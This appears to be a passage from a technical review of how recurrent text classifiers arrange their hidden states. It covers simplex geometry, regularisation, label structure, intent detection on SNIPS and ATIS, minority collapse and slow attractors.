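A network with large readouts could keep its activity small instead of making it nearly perpendicular to the readouts. Schuessler and colleagues found such solutions when they trained networks without noise to produce a sine wave. If the initial network was chaotic, training made only tiny changes to its states, and the output became inaccurate soon after the period covered by training. If the initial network's activity died away, training produced a very small oscillation, which noise then destroyed.

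Adding noise during training eliminated both kinds of solution. The networks developed large, stable oscillations that were almost perpendicular to the readout. A large readout also amplifies noise in its own direction, so the networks slowly learned a negative feedback loop that damped it.

Noise can also rotate a readout when some directions are noisier than others. *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) studies a linear network that integrates its input. If the input pushes the state along u, all directions decay at the required rate, and the noise has covariance S, the best readout is proportional to S⁻¹u. For example, if u has equal components in two directions with noise variances of 4 and 1, the best readout is 31 degrees away from u, towards the quieter direction. This misalignment remains if only the readout can adapt. If all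 the weights start small and learn together, the input direction moves as well, and both it and the readout settle along the quietest direction.

### Could a text classifier become oblique?

Oblique solutions were more likely in the networks of Schuessler and colleagues than in text classifiers because those networks had to match exact output values under a squared-error loss. A long readout pointing along the main activity would have overshot those values. Cross-entropy sets no exact output value to match, so when the answer is right, a longer aligned readout only raises the probability the network assigns to it.

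They also trained without weight decay. With an L2 penalty, the stationary-point formula limits how far a readout can extend in any direction e of length 1:

|r_i · e| ≤ (1/2λ) · rms(y_i - p_i) · rms(h_T · e)

Here rms means the root mean square over documents. If the final states are centred and one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, its limit is a tenth as large. A strong penalty therefore discourages readouts that rely on low-variance directions.

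This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that readouts follow the leading components. A large drift shared by all documents could be the first principal component of the explored states, and every readout could be perpendicular to it while pointing exactly at its class mean. Measuring the cosine between readouts and centred class means avoids mistaking this for misalignment with the classes.

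Regression can recover a readout even when the readout uses directions with little variance. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, the direction that best predicts a network's choice from its activity appears to match the output weights closely, but this doesn't show that the network is aligned in Schuessler and colleagues' sense.

Alignment can also depend on how many states a network must represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes networks of 150 units that imitate a random process with hidden states and three possible outputs. As the number of hidden states rose from two to five, the three readout vectors moved steadily out of the plane that contained the networks' main activity. The networks increasingly controlled their output probabilities through small changes on top of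 a shared motion.

A text classifier trained with cross-entropy and a substantial L2 penalty is unlikely to become oblique, but one trained with a weak penalty and large initial readouts might. One could test this by training toy-language classifiers with several initial readout sizes and penalty strengths, then measuring the readouts' cosines with the class means and the accuracy that remains when only the first N-1 components reach the readout. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues measured cosines between readouts and clusters of final states in networks that detect the intent of a request, but they did not vary the initial readout size in this way.

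## How do label structure and regularisation change the shape?

News topics exclude one another and have no natural order. Aitken and colleagues also trained networks on labels that form a scale, such as star ratings, and on labels that can apply together, such as emotions. Neither kind of label produced a regular simplex. A strong L2 penalty also changed the shape when the labels stayed the same.

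### Star ratings

With five unordered classes, the hidden states fill a four-dimensional simplex. When the classes were the star ratings of Yelp or Amazon reviews, the hidden states instead lay close to a plane that held over 98% of their variance. One direction in the plane roughly tracks sentiment, from bad to good, and the other roughly tracks intensity, which separates one-star and five-star reviews from those in the middle.

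An invented example shows why a network would store intensity as well as sentiment. Suppose the words below appear at these rates per 1,000 words of reviews with each rating, and all other words are equally common across ratings.

| Word | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| amazing | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 18 |
| okay | 4 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| awful | 18 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
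| the | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

One review contains "okay" twice, and another contains "amazing" and "awful" once each. Both are neutral in sentiment. If the five ratings are equally common and words occur independently, we can multiply the rates to get the probability of each rating. The chance of three stars is 38% for the first review but 21% for the second, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. A network that stored only sentiment would put both reviews at the same point and give them the same probabilities.

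The logits show the same thing. Number the ratings from k = -2 for one star to k = 2 for five stars, and let s be the total sentiment and t the total intensity. Then a suitable set of logits is

y_k = k s + k² t

When s is zero, a negative t concentrates the probability on three stars, and a positive t splits it between one star and five. If t is fixed at -1/2, the hidden states need only a line, and the predicted rating still rises with s: three stars for s between -0.5 and 0.5, four stars from there to 1.5, and five stars above that. So one dimension is enough to rank reviews, and the second allows the network's confidence to vary.

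Aitken and colleagues reproduced the plane with a toy language in which each word has a score for sentiment and a score for intensity, and the rating depends on both totals. A simpler language with only sentiment scores matched the review networks less well. This makes sense if real reviews contain words like "okay", which are evidence for the middle ratings and not just a lack of evidence for the extremes.

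The plane also depends on the loss. *Neural Collapse in Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression* (2025) analyses a loss for ordered labels, in which the network computes a single score and compares it with a series of thresholds. The class means collapse onto a line, because there is only one readout vector and variation in other directions does not reduce the loss. Softmax has a separate readout for every rating and treats the ratings as unordered, so any order in the hidden states of the review networks has to come from the text.

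### Predicting the dimension from word counts

Latent semantic analysis can find the two dimensions in the table without training a network. It uses singular value decomposition to express the table as a sum of patterns, each with a weight for every word, a weight for every class and a singular value that measures the pattern's strength. Subtracting each word's average across the classes beforehand removes the part of the table that has no effect on the softmax output.

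The average rate of "amazing" is 8, so its row becomes (-6, -5, -2, 3, 10). This equals

4 × (-2, -1, 0, 1, 2) + 1 × (2, -1, -2, -1, 2)

The row for "awful" combines the same two class profiles, sentiment (-2, -1, 0, 1, 2) and intensity (2, -1, -2, -1, 2), with weights -4 and 1. The row for "okay" has weights 0 and -2, and the row for "the" is now all zeros. The two singular values are 17.9 and 9.2. Their squares are proportional to the variance in each pattern, so sentiment accounts for 79% of the table's variance and intensity for 21%. There is no third pattern, so an evidence-counting network needs two dimensions for these five classes.

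If each of the five classes has its own evidence word instead, the same calculation gives four equal singular values, and the predicted dimension is four. Both cases have five classes, but neighbouring star ratings share much of their vocabulary. Aitken and colleagues make the general point in their conference slides: "Correlations between classes can alter manifold dimensionality".

With real text, small irregularities in the counts keep every singular value above zero, so the prediction depends on a cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 75% of the variance would predict a line. The method also doesn't account for word order or the loss, so it would predict the same plane for a network trained with the threshold loss, which needs only a line.

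In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) later found a similar relation in language models, treating each possible next word as a class. Their table records whether a word ever follows a given context in the training text, not how often, and they centre it by subtracting the average over the vocabulary. In their analysis, the singular value decomposition of this centred table determines how a trained model arranges its vectors for words and contexts.

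They illustrated this with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. They also predict that models learn the stronger patterns first during training. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), on which their work builds, likewise computes the expected geometry from the data alone.

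Both use the unconstrained features model, which leaves out the word-by-word updates of a recurrent classifier. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also assume at least as many dimensions as words in the vocabulary. The theory therefore supports the idea that word statistics shape the geometry but doesn't explain how a recurrent network accumulates evidence.

### Labels that can occur together

A comment can express both admiration and surprise, or neither. A network for such a task usually makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, with the probability

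p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(-y_i))

When each label has its own sigmoid output, adding 10 to every logit pushes all the probabilities towards 1, whereas under softmax it would change nothing. Every direction in logit space now affects the loss, so N independent labels need N dimensions instead of N-1.

In toy languages with independent labels, Aitken and colleagues found that the hidden states formed a square for two labels and a cube for three. Each corner stands for one combination of answers. Moving along one edge changes the network's answer for one label without affecting the others.

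Three yes-or-no labels have eight possible combinations. If each combination were an exclusive class with its own evidence words, we would expect a seven-dimensional simplex, with all 28 pairs of corners equally far apart. In a cube, 12 pairs differ in one label, 12 in two and 4 in all three, and their distances are in the ratio 1 : √2 : √3. The cube needs three dimensions instead of seven because evidence for a label means the same thing whatever the other two labels are.

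The number of dimensions needed here depends on whether the labels interact, not on the number of output classes. A softmax over the eight label combinations can also work in three dimensions if its readouts point at the corners of a cube. Each combination's logit is then a sum of three terms, one per label, and its probability is the product of three separate yes-or-no probabilities. This fails when the labels interact, for example when two emotions are each common but rarely occur in the same comment.

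Aitken and colleagues also used small sets of labels from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments tagged with emotions. The hidden states resembled those for the toy languages, but the result was sensitive to class balance. Part of this sensitivity could come from the measurement. Suppose the final states are at the corners of a perfect square, one label applies to half the comments, and the other independently applies to 1%. The variances along the two sides are in the ratio 0.25 to 0.0099. One component then holds 96% of the variance and PR is 1.08, so the square looks like a line by both measures.

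Imbalance can also change what a network learns, because a rare label contributes little to the loss. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry* for documents with a fixed number of labels. They write each set of labels as a list of zeros and ones and look for the contrast between labels that varies least across the training data. If that variation is close to zero, the data contain little information about the contrast.

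If four labels occur only in the pairs {1,2} and {3,4}, the data cannot be used to distinguish label 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Ma and colleagues call the contrast between the two pairs invisible in this example, but by their own definition that contrast has a variation of 1, while the contrasts within the pairs have a variation of 0. In GoEmotions, emotions that usually occur together would be hard to separate for the same reason.

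Ma and colleagues study a different loss from the separate yes-or-no decisions, and the difference affects the shape. The pick-all-label loss uses one softmax over all the labels and sums the cross-entropy losses for the labels that apply. In *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) proved that in the unconstrained features model, with balanced single-label examples, the best solution keeps a regular simplex for examples with one label. In that solution, the mean for examples with several labels is a scaled average of the means for those labels. The researchers observed the same pattern in image classifiers.

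With three labels, the three single-label means point 120 degrees apart in a plane. The mean for labels 1 and 2 points halfway between their directions, directly away from label 3. The means for the six sets of one or two labels therefore point in six evenly spaced directions, the same as those of six corners of a cube viewed along a diagonal through its centre. The other two corners, for no labels and all three, would both appear at the centre.

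The drawback of this flatter arrangement is that softmax gives relative scores, which Li and colleagues note come with no natural rule for deciding how many labels apply. With separate decisions, each label has its own threshold, but the network has to keep the extra dimension. A cube therefore requires both documents with several labels and a loss that scores each label independently.

### Stronger penalties remove dimensions

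The larger the L2 penalty, the more a direction of variation in the hidden states must improve the network's predictions to remain after training. Aitken and colleagues found that as they raised the penalty, two-dimensional arrangements of hidden states became one-dimensional and then shrank to a point.

A linear network shows how this can happen in steps. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, study networks that multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn, with squared-error loss and an L2 penalty of strength β on every matrix. Suppose that the inputs have equal variance in all directions and that the relation between inputs and targets has a singular value η in some direction. With two matrices, the cheapest way to produce a strength s in that direction costs 2βs, so the network minimises

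(s - η)² + 2βs

The minimum is at s = η - β, or at zero if β is larger than η. Directions with η = 0.9 and η = 0.5 both remain at β = 0.4. At β = 0.6 only the stronger one remains, and above 0.9 the network no longer responds to its input. The data determine the order in which the directions disappear.

With three matrices the cost is 3βs^(2/3), and the strength falls suddenly instead of fading to zero. A nonzero strength can be stable only if

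(η - s) s^(1/3) = β

The left-hand side is largest at s = η/4. For η = 0.9 and η = 0.8, this gives limits of 0.41 and 0.35 for β. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment in which the test error changed suddenly at 0.42 and 0.36 for these values of η. At each of these points, the number of directions in the network changed by one.

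These formulas don't apply directly to text classifiers, which have gates and use cross-entropy. But the steps also occur in nonlinear networks. Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, found several transitions as they raised the penalty on a network that classified handwritten digits with cross-entropy loss.

For star ratings, the linear theory suggests that a network should lose intensity before sentiment as the penalty increases, because intensity has the smaller singular value. In the three-class toy language, the two directions have equal singular values, so they should disappear at the same penalty. If the hidden states of such a network change from a triangle to a line before collapsing to a point, something outside the linear theory must break the symmetry, such as small differences between the random initial weights.

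Some networks whose arrangement had shrunk to a point still classified documents better than chance, which Aitken and colleagues left unexplained. The final states of at least some documents must still differ slightly, because identical states would give every document the same answer. The network may no longer integrate evidence but still respond to the last few words. For example, if a word's effect on the hidden state halves at every step, the last word keeps its full effect and a word five steps earlier keeps about 3%. The end of a news item could then be enough to beat chance. One could test this by replacing the last ten words of each document with neutral ones and checking whether accuracy falls to chance.

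### How the AG News tetrahedron becomes a square

A strong penalty can flatten the four-class AG News tetrahedron into a square in three ways, depending on which classes end up at opposite corners. In 26 of 30 runs, Sports was opposite Business and World was opposite Sci/Tech. If all three arrangements were equally likely in each run, we would expect about ten such runs, and the chance of 26 or more would be about two in a billion.

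The word statistics explain this preference. Aitken and colleagues found a correlation of -0.81 between the evidence that words give for Sports and for Business, so words that support one usually count against the other. To see why that matters, place the four classes at alternate corners of a cube:

- Sports at (1, 1, 1)
- Business at (-1, -1, 1)
- World at (1, -1, -1)
- Sci/Tech at (-1, 1, -1)

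These points form a regular tetrahedron. Dropping the third coordinate leaves a square with Sports opposite Business. That coordinate separates Sports and Business from World and Sci/Tech, so the text should support this distinction most weakly.

Suppose that we measure each word's evidence relative to its average over the four classes, and that the evidence for Sports and the evidence for Business both have variance σ² across words. The lost contrast is then proportional to the sum of the two, whose variance is

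2σ²(1 + R)

where R is their correlation. In a perfectly symmetric vocabulary, R would be -1/3 for every pair of classes, and the variance would be 1.33σ². With R = -0.81 it is only 0.38σ², less than a third as much. A penalty that removes the weakest direction first would therefore remove this one.

The loss of accuracy should also be limited, because this square fails on documents with strong evidence for both Sports and Business, and those should be rare.

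The data can therefore suggest which direction a network is most likely to lose. But the penalty at which the network loses it also depends on the architecture, since the UGRNN formed a square throughout.

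## Does the simplex appear in networks trained to detect intents?

Networks that detect intents show some features of the simplex pattern but use fewer dimensions than it predicts. An intent is what a user wants from a request, such as hearing a song or a weather forecast. Intents are mutually exclusive and have no natural order, so seven of them should give a six-dimensional simplex. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, found that small networks solve this task in four or five dimensions. In January 2026, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues extended the analysis to a dataset dominated by a single intent, where several rare intents had no clear region of their own.

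### Seven balanced intents

The SNIPS dataset contains 14,484 English requests to a voice assistant, such as "Play twenties on Groove Shark", split almost evenly among seven intents. The researchers trained vanilla RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs, most with 10 to 20 hidden units, using cross-entropy loss and Adam. They used no weight penalty or dropout, ended training when validation accuracy stopped improving, and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

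In the main example, with 20 hidden units and 10-dimensional word vectors, the explored states of the GRU and the vanilla network needed four principal components to reach 95% of the variance, and those of the LSTM needed five. The count changed with the size of the hidden layer and of the word vectors, although the number of classes stayed at seven. For every word-vector size tested, at least one hidden-layer size let the network solve the task in fewer than six dimensions without losing accuracy.

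To check whether the states form clusters, the researchers used the silhouette score. For one state, let a be its average distance to the other states in its cluster, and b its average distance to the states in the nearest other cluster. The score is

s = (b - a) / max(a, b)

It runs from -1 to 1. A state with a = 1 and b = 4 scores 0.75, a state midway between two clusters scores about 0, and a state closer to another cluster than to its own scores below 0.

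They split the final states into seven groups with K-means, an algorithm that looks for compact groups without using the labels. The average silhouette was between 0.72 and 0.83 across nine combinations of network type and size. For the explored states it was only 0.49 to 0.54, as expected when every path begins at the same point. These scores show that compact clusters exist. They don't show that each cluster holds one intent, but the networks' accuracy of above 93% makes that likely.

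The readout vectors also point toward the clusters. The mean cosine between a readout and the centre of its matching cluster was between 0.93 and 0.96, or about 16 to 22 degrees. Two random vectors in 16 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.25. Comparing readouts with cluster centres tests alignment more directly than comparing readouts with one another, although this comparison measures the centres from the zero vector instead of from the average of all the classes. The result also shows that readouts can align closely with the final states without a weight penalty during training.

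These tight clusters resemble neural collapse more than they resemble the evenly filled triangles of the news classifiers. The difference probably comes from the task. A phrase like "weather forecast" is almost enough to identify the intent, so the network rarely has to preserve a narrow margin between two classes until the end of the sentence.

### Do the clusters form a regular simplex?

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues report that the cluster centres are roughly equidistant from the initial state. In a GRU with 16 units, for example, the mean distance was 4.75 and the standard deviation 0.56. But a regular simplex requires the centres to be equidistant from one another.

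Seven points at the corners of a regular heptagon lie in a plane, all equally far from its centre. If the readouts have equal length and each aligns perfectly with its own corner, a network with this arrangement classifies all seven intents correctly, and its clusters can be arbitrarily tight. But the distances between corners range from 0.87 to 1.95 times the distance to the centre, while in a regular simplex with seven corners all 21 distances are 1.53 times that distance. Tight clusters, aligned readouts and equal distances from the centre are therefore not enough to identify a simplex.

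The reported average distance from the start, 4.75, is also puzzling because it exceeds the maximum for a 16-unit GRU with the usual tanh activation. Each unit stays between -1 and 1, so a state can be at most √16 = 4 from the zero vector, where every path begins. Perhaps the researchers rescaled the states or measured from a different point. A table of the 21 distances between cluster centres would avoid the problem, since it needs no reference point.

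The dimension is better evidence against a regular simplex. If the states filled one evenly, four components would capture only 67% of the variance and five only 83%, both short of 95%.

### Why fewer than six dimensions?

One possible reason is that the researchers pooled the states from every step, since a large drift shared by all sentences can hide other directions. But for a regular six-dimensional simplex to look four-dimensional at the 95% threshold, the drift would need 54 times the variance of each simplex direction. That seems unlikely when the paths for different intents head towards different regions. Aitken and colleagues also pooled all the explored states and still found N-1 dimensions.

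Pooling could also affect the measured dimension if the network separates some intents early in the sentence and others only near the end, because the directions that separate the later ones would contribute little to the pooled variance. Calculating the dimension from the final states alone, or from the seven cluster centres, would test this.

The small layers are a second possible explanation. Six dimensions fit easily into 10 or 20 units, but the networks of Aitken and colleagues had at least 128, and the SNIPS results changed with layer size. Training networks of 128 or 256 units on the same task would make the comparison fairer.

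The missing weight penalty could either lower or raise the dimension of the states. In the heptagon, a state at one corner scores only slightly higher for its own class than for a neighbouring one. To get the same margin as in a regular simplex, the product of the state and readout lengths must be about three times as large. A weight penalty discourages such long readouts, so leaving it out removes one pressure against crowded arrangements. But Aitken and colleagues found that weak penalties can raise the dimension of the states. The absence of a penalty therefore doesn't easily explain why SNIPS networks use too few dimensions.

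The intents may also share vocabulary. Requests to play a song and to add one to a playlist have many words in common, as do reviews with neighbouring star ratings. Latent semantic analysis of the SNIPS word counts would show whether all six contrasts are equally strong in the text. If two of them were weak, an evidence-counting account would predict four or five dimensions, and only the assumption of symmetric classes would be wrong.

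### A few attractors instead of a sheet

The researchers searched for slow points, starting from more than 25,000 hidden states that the networks had visited. They found a few stable points and a few saddle points, some of them unstable in more than one direction, rather than a continuous sheet. In each network below, the word vectors had the same dimension as the hidden layer.

| Type of point | GRU, 10 units | GRU, 16 units | Vanilla, 10 units | Vanilla, 16 units |
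|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Saddle, one unstable direction | 6 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Saddle, several unstable directions | 1 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Every network has fewer stable points than intents. The 16-unit GRU has only three, so at least four of its seven clusters have no stable point of their own. If the GRU kept running without input after the last word, the states of some different intents would eventually reach the same stable point. It can still classify the request because its output is taken right after the last word, before the states merge.

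This looks quite different from the slow triangle that Aitken and colleagues found, but part of the difference may come from the search. The SNIPS search kept only points where the state moves less than about 0.00014 per step. For a GRU trained on three-class AG News, Aitken and colleagues used a limit about 20 times higher, a tenth of the inverse document length (about 0.003 per step), and a whole triangular region fell below it. The slowest places were near the triangle's corners, so the SNIPS cut-off might have reduced the triangle to a few separate points as well.

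Ságodi and colleagues showed that isolated fixed points can sit on a slow surface when a continuous attractor is slightly perturbed. SNIPS requests are also short. "What is the weather forecast for Garrison" has seven words, so a state that drifts by 0.003 per step barely moves while the network reads it. Mapping how fast the hidden state moves between the stable points would show whether the SNIPS networks have a slow surface too.

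### When one intent dominates

ATIS, a dataset of requests for airline travel information, is far less balanced. It contains 5,871 requests with 26 intents, and 73.7% of the requests have the intent "flight". Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained a GRU with 64 hidden units on it, this time with dropout, and analysed the 16 intents that appear in both the training and test sets.

The GRU reached 93.7% accuracy on these intents. But always answering "flight" would already be right for 71% of the test sentences. The average recall, which counts each intent equally, is only about 68%. (Recall is the share of an intent's sentences that the network identifies correctly.)

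Nine components accounted for 95% of the variance, fewer than the 15 that a simplex with 16 corners would need. This comparison is hard to interpret because rare classes contribute little to the covariance, even when their states are far from the others. For example, 6 of the 888 test sentences belong to the class "Meal".

To explain the differences between intents, the researchers split classification into two requirements:

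- In geometric separation, the recurrent layer brings an intent's final states into a region of their own. They measured this with the silhouette score.
- In readout alignment, the intent's readout points towards that region. They measured this with the cosine between the readout and the average final state.

*Bias in Intent Detection* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2025) had earlier proposed clustering and alignment as measures of bias, along with a measure based on the paths of sentences. In the ATIS analysis, the silhouette uses the true labels instead of K-means clusters, because K-means would divide the crowded region of rare intents badly. The ATIS and SNIPS silhouettes are therefore not directly comparable.

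The table below gives the results for five intents. Precision is the share of sentences assigned to an intent that belong to it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

| Intent | Training sentences | Test sentences | F1 | Silhouette | Readout cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| meal | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | -0.21 | 0.38 |
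| flight_no | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| aircraft | 81 | 9 | 0.71 | -0.13 | 0.91 |
| quantity | 51 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues identify four patterns. "Flight" and four other common intents have well-separated states, aligned readouts and high F1. "Meal", "distance", "city" and the combined label "flight+airfare" do poorly on all three measures, which the researchers call geometric collapse. For "flight_no", a request for a flight number, the states are as well separated as those of "flight", but the readout is 55 degrees from their average. "Aircraft", "airport", "capacity" and "flight_time" have states that overlap with those of other intents, but their readouts align well enough for fairly high F1.

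### How far to trust the diagnosis

Distinguishing poor separation from poor alignment is useful because they need different repairs. But there is little evidence for the four patterns. They come from one architecture on one dataset, and seven of the 16 intents have fewer than ten test sentences. "Flight_time" has only one. A cluster with a single member has no internal distances, so its silhouette is 0 by convention, and the 0.00 that places "flight_time" in the fourth pattern does not measure overlap.

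"Quantity" doesn't fit any of the patterns. Its silhouette is the highest of all 16 and its readout aligns well, but its F1 is only 0.55. The network correctly classified all three of its test sentences but also assigned about five sentences from other intents to it. Neither the silhouette nor the alignment reflects these false positives, because both are computed only from the states that truly belong to the intent.

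A linear readout can also separate classes well when the silhouette is low. Suppose two classes lie along parallel lines, each 10 units long and 1 unit apart. States in the same class are on average 3.3 units apart, and states in different classes are 3.6 units apart, so the silhouette is below 0.1. Yet a straight boundary between the lines separates the classes perfectly. The fourth pattern may therefore reflect elongated clusters, which would make its good classification less surprising.

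Across the 16 intents, F1 correlates at about 0.83 with the readout cosine and 0.52 with the silhouette. Alignment is clearly the better predictor here, but part of this correlation is automatic, because a network is unlikely to classify an intent correctly if its readout points away from most of that intent's states. The cosine also leaves out the readout's length and the constant added to the score, either of which could cause the errors on "flight_no".

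One could test the diagnosis by freezing the recurrent layer and retraining only the readouts, with equal weight for each intent. If "flight_no" then improved on new sentences and "meal" did not, there would be much stronger evidence that the two intents fail for different reasons.

Rarity doesn't explain all the failures either. "Airport" and "distance" each have 20 training sentences, but F1 is 0.85 for "airport" and 0.33 for "distance". Sentences labeled "flight+airfare" are requests for both flights and fares, so we would expect their states to lie between the larger "flight" and "airfare" clusters even if the label were common.

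### Minority collapse

Research on image classifiers suggests why rare classes can become hard to tell apart. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied a version of the unconstrained features model that limits the average squared lengths of the features and readouts. Balanced classes again produce a regular simplex. When a few classes are large and a few are small, the readouts of the small classes move closer together as the imbalance grows. Beyond a certain ratio of class sizes, they merge into a single vector, so the network gives all the small classes the same probability. Fang and colleagues named this minority collapse.

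It happens because keeping two rare classes apart uses up some of the limited length but improves the loss on only a few examples. The squared-error model of neural collapse, with penalties λ_W on the readouts and λ_H on the features, makes this trade-off explicit. Let two classes have n examples each in a dataset of M examples. The contrast between them has a singular value of √n in the matrix of labels, and the penalties subtract M√(λ_W λ_H) from it. The contrast therefore survives only if

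n > M² λ_W λ_H

With 400 examples and both penalties at 0.01, the number of examples per class, n, must be above 16. Four classes of 100 are well above this threshold. If two classes have 190 examples each and the other two have 10 each, the best solution no longer distinguishes the two small classes.

For cross-entropy loss, Fang and colleagues proved only that the rare readouts merge as the imbalance ratio goes to infinity, and found the finite threshold numerically. Hong and Ling later derived the exact threshold in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) and showed that the angles between class means depend on the class sizes. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) gives the corresponding threshold as a number of examples for networks whose features cannot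 be negative. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that minority collapse also occurs in contrastive learning, which trains features by comparing examples with one another.

Fang and colleagues confirmed the prediction in real image networks, which they trained with weight decay for 350 passes through the data. In one experiment with clothing images, they kept six training images in each rare class and raised the number in each common class from six to 6,000. This reduced test accuracy on the rare classes, and one type of network classified only 15% to 20% of the rare test images correctly.

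The ATIS training data are similarly imbalanced, with 611 "flight" sentences for every "meal" sentence, and the network's rare intents also lie close together. But the published cosines compare each readout with its own intent's states, while minority collapse concerns the angles between the readouts of different rare classes, so the ATIS readouts could fail to align with their states without merging with each other. Fang and colleagues also trace the collapse to weight decay, and the ATIS training procedure lists dropout and early stopping but no weight penalty. Early stopping could have a similar effect, since six sentences give the "meal" readout very few updates in the right direction before training ends.

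Giving rare classes more weight can restore the simplex, at least in theory. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* for a loss that averages over the examples in each class, then over the classes. If all features and readouts have length 1, the best solution is a regular simplex with aligned readouts, whatever the class sizes.

Fang and colleagues had tried nearly the same remedy, repeating each rare image during training. In the network type that had scored 15% to 20%, this raised accuracy on rare classes to between 31% and 57%, depending on how many classes were rare. Repeating the images 1,000 times, which balances the classes fully, never gave the best result. A network can arrange a class's six training images perfectly and still learn too little about what other images of that class look like.

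## How much does the geometry reveal about the computation?

If a text classifier's hidden states fill a simplex and its readouts point at the corners, the natural explanation is that the network adds up evidence for each class, maintains the running totals, and picks the class with the most evidence. Aitken and colleagues also support this explanation with measurements of word deflections, slow points and time constants. The geometry alone shows which states the trained network visited, but not which directions the network relied on or what it would have done from a different state.

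### Word order and low-variance directions

A network that only counts evidence gives the same answer when the words of a review are shuffled. Aitken and colleagues used this to test networks trained on five-star Yelp reviews with different L2 penalties. The weakly regularised networks beat a bag-of-words model and were less accurate on shuffled reviews, so they were using word order. As the penalty rose, the networks lost this ability first, and their accuracy became the same on shuffled and unshuffled reviews.

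The slow points of the weakly regularised networks extended beyond two dimensions, but the first two principal components still almost separated them by predicted rating. This is the best argument for inferring a mechanism from the leading components, since integration in a plane determines most of the answers and the rest of the computation is a correction. For a particular review, though, the correction can decide the answer, and a plot of the leading components won't show how that correction works.

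*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* examines such a correction in two-class networks. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first trained a GRU on a toy language whose words have values from -2 to 2. It also has an intensifier, which doubles the value of the next word, and a negator, which flips the values of the next four. Ordinary words such as "good" moved the hidden state along the line of slow points. "Not" moved it off the line, into a region where "good" pushed the state the opposite way. The state then relaxed back to the line, and "good" regained its usual effect.

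To find such words in real reviews, they calculated how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian of a GRU trained on Yelp. The input Jacobian describes the network's response to the next word. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". The states that followed these words lay mostly in a plane at right angles to the line, with 96.2% of their variance in two components. Displacements in this plane decayed with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens.

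A short formula describes the effect. If h* is a point on the line and h_mod is the state after a modifier word, then

J_inp(h_mod) ≈ J_inp(h*) + Σ_p [(h_mod - h*) · m_p] A_p

Each m_p is a direction off the line, and the matrix A_p describes how moving in that direction changes the response to every word. Three such terms captured 98% of the variation in the input Jacobian across modifier words.

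In a simplified example with one term, let m be the displacement off the line. Suppose m is 1 just after "not", and "good" adds 1 - 2m to the running total instead of 1. Then "not good" adds -1. If m decays with a time constant of 4.3 tokens, "good" adds almost nothing when three words separate it from "not", and 0.8 when ten do.

An ordinary PCA plot misses these excursions because they lie outside the top two components of all the hidden states, but they do affect accuracy. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed a three-dimensional modifier subspace from the hidden state at every step, the GRU still integrated positive and negative words but no longer responded to "not" or "extremely". This lowered its accuracy about as much as shuffling the reviews did, which was about four percentage points. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace had a negligible effect.

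They also gave a bag-of-words model decaying modifier effects and extra weight for words near the start and end of a review. This raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%, close to the GRU's 95.84%. The improvement is good evidence that they had identified most of what the GRU does beyond counting. Aitken and colleagues think their networks with more than two classes probably handle context in a similar way, but they didn't study how.

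### How slow is slow enough?

Without input, an exact attractor would hold the hidden state in place forever. Aitken and colleagues mapped the speed of a trained network's hidden state across the AG News triangle, and perpendicular slices through the map show a thin sheet on which the state moves less than about 0.003 per step without input. A state that stays on the sheet therefore drifts by less than about 0.1 over a 35-word news item. Whether this is small depends on how far each word moves the state. If a typical evidence word moved it by 0.5, the drift would amount to at most about a fifth of one word's effect.

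Ságodi and colleagues proved a similar limit for continuous-time systems, in which the average memory error after time t is at most t times the highest drift speed. They then trained vanilla networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 64 to 256 units to remember an angle or to track a heading from its rate of turning. Every solution they found had a slow ring. The ring usually consisted of alternating stable points and saddles connected by slow paths, but in a few cases the state kept circulating slowly instead. Over the 256 steps used in training, the memory errors stayed within the theoretical limit.

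Differences between the networks appeared when they had to remember for longer. If a ring has n evenly spaced stable points and the state drifts to the nearest one, the average final error is 90/n degrees, which is 22.5 degrees for four points and 7.5 for twelve. Two networks that perform equally well during training can therefore have very different errors after a longer delay.

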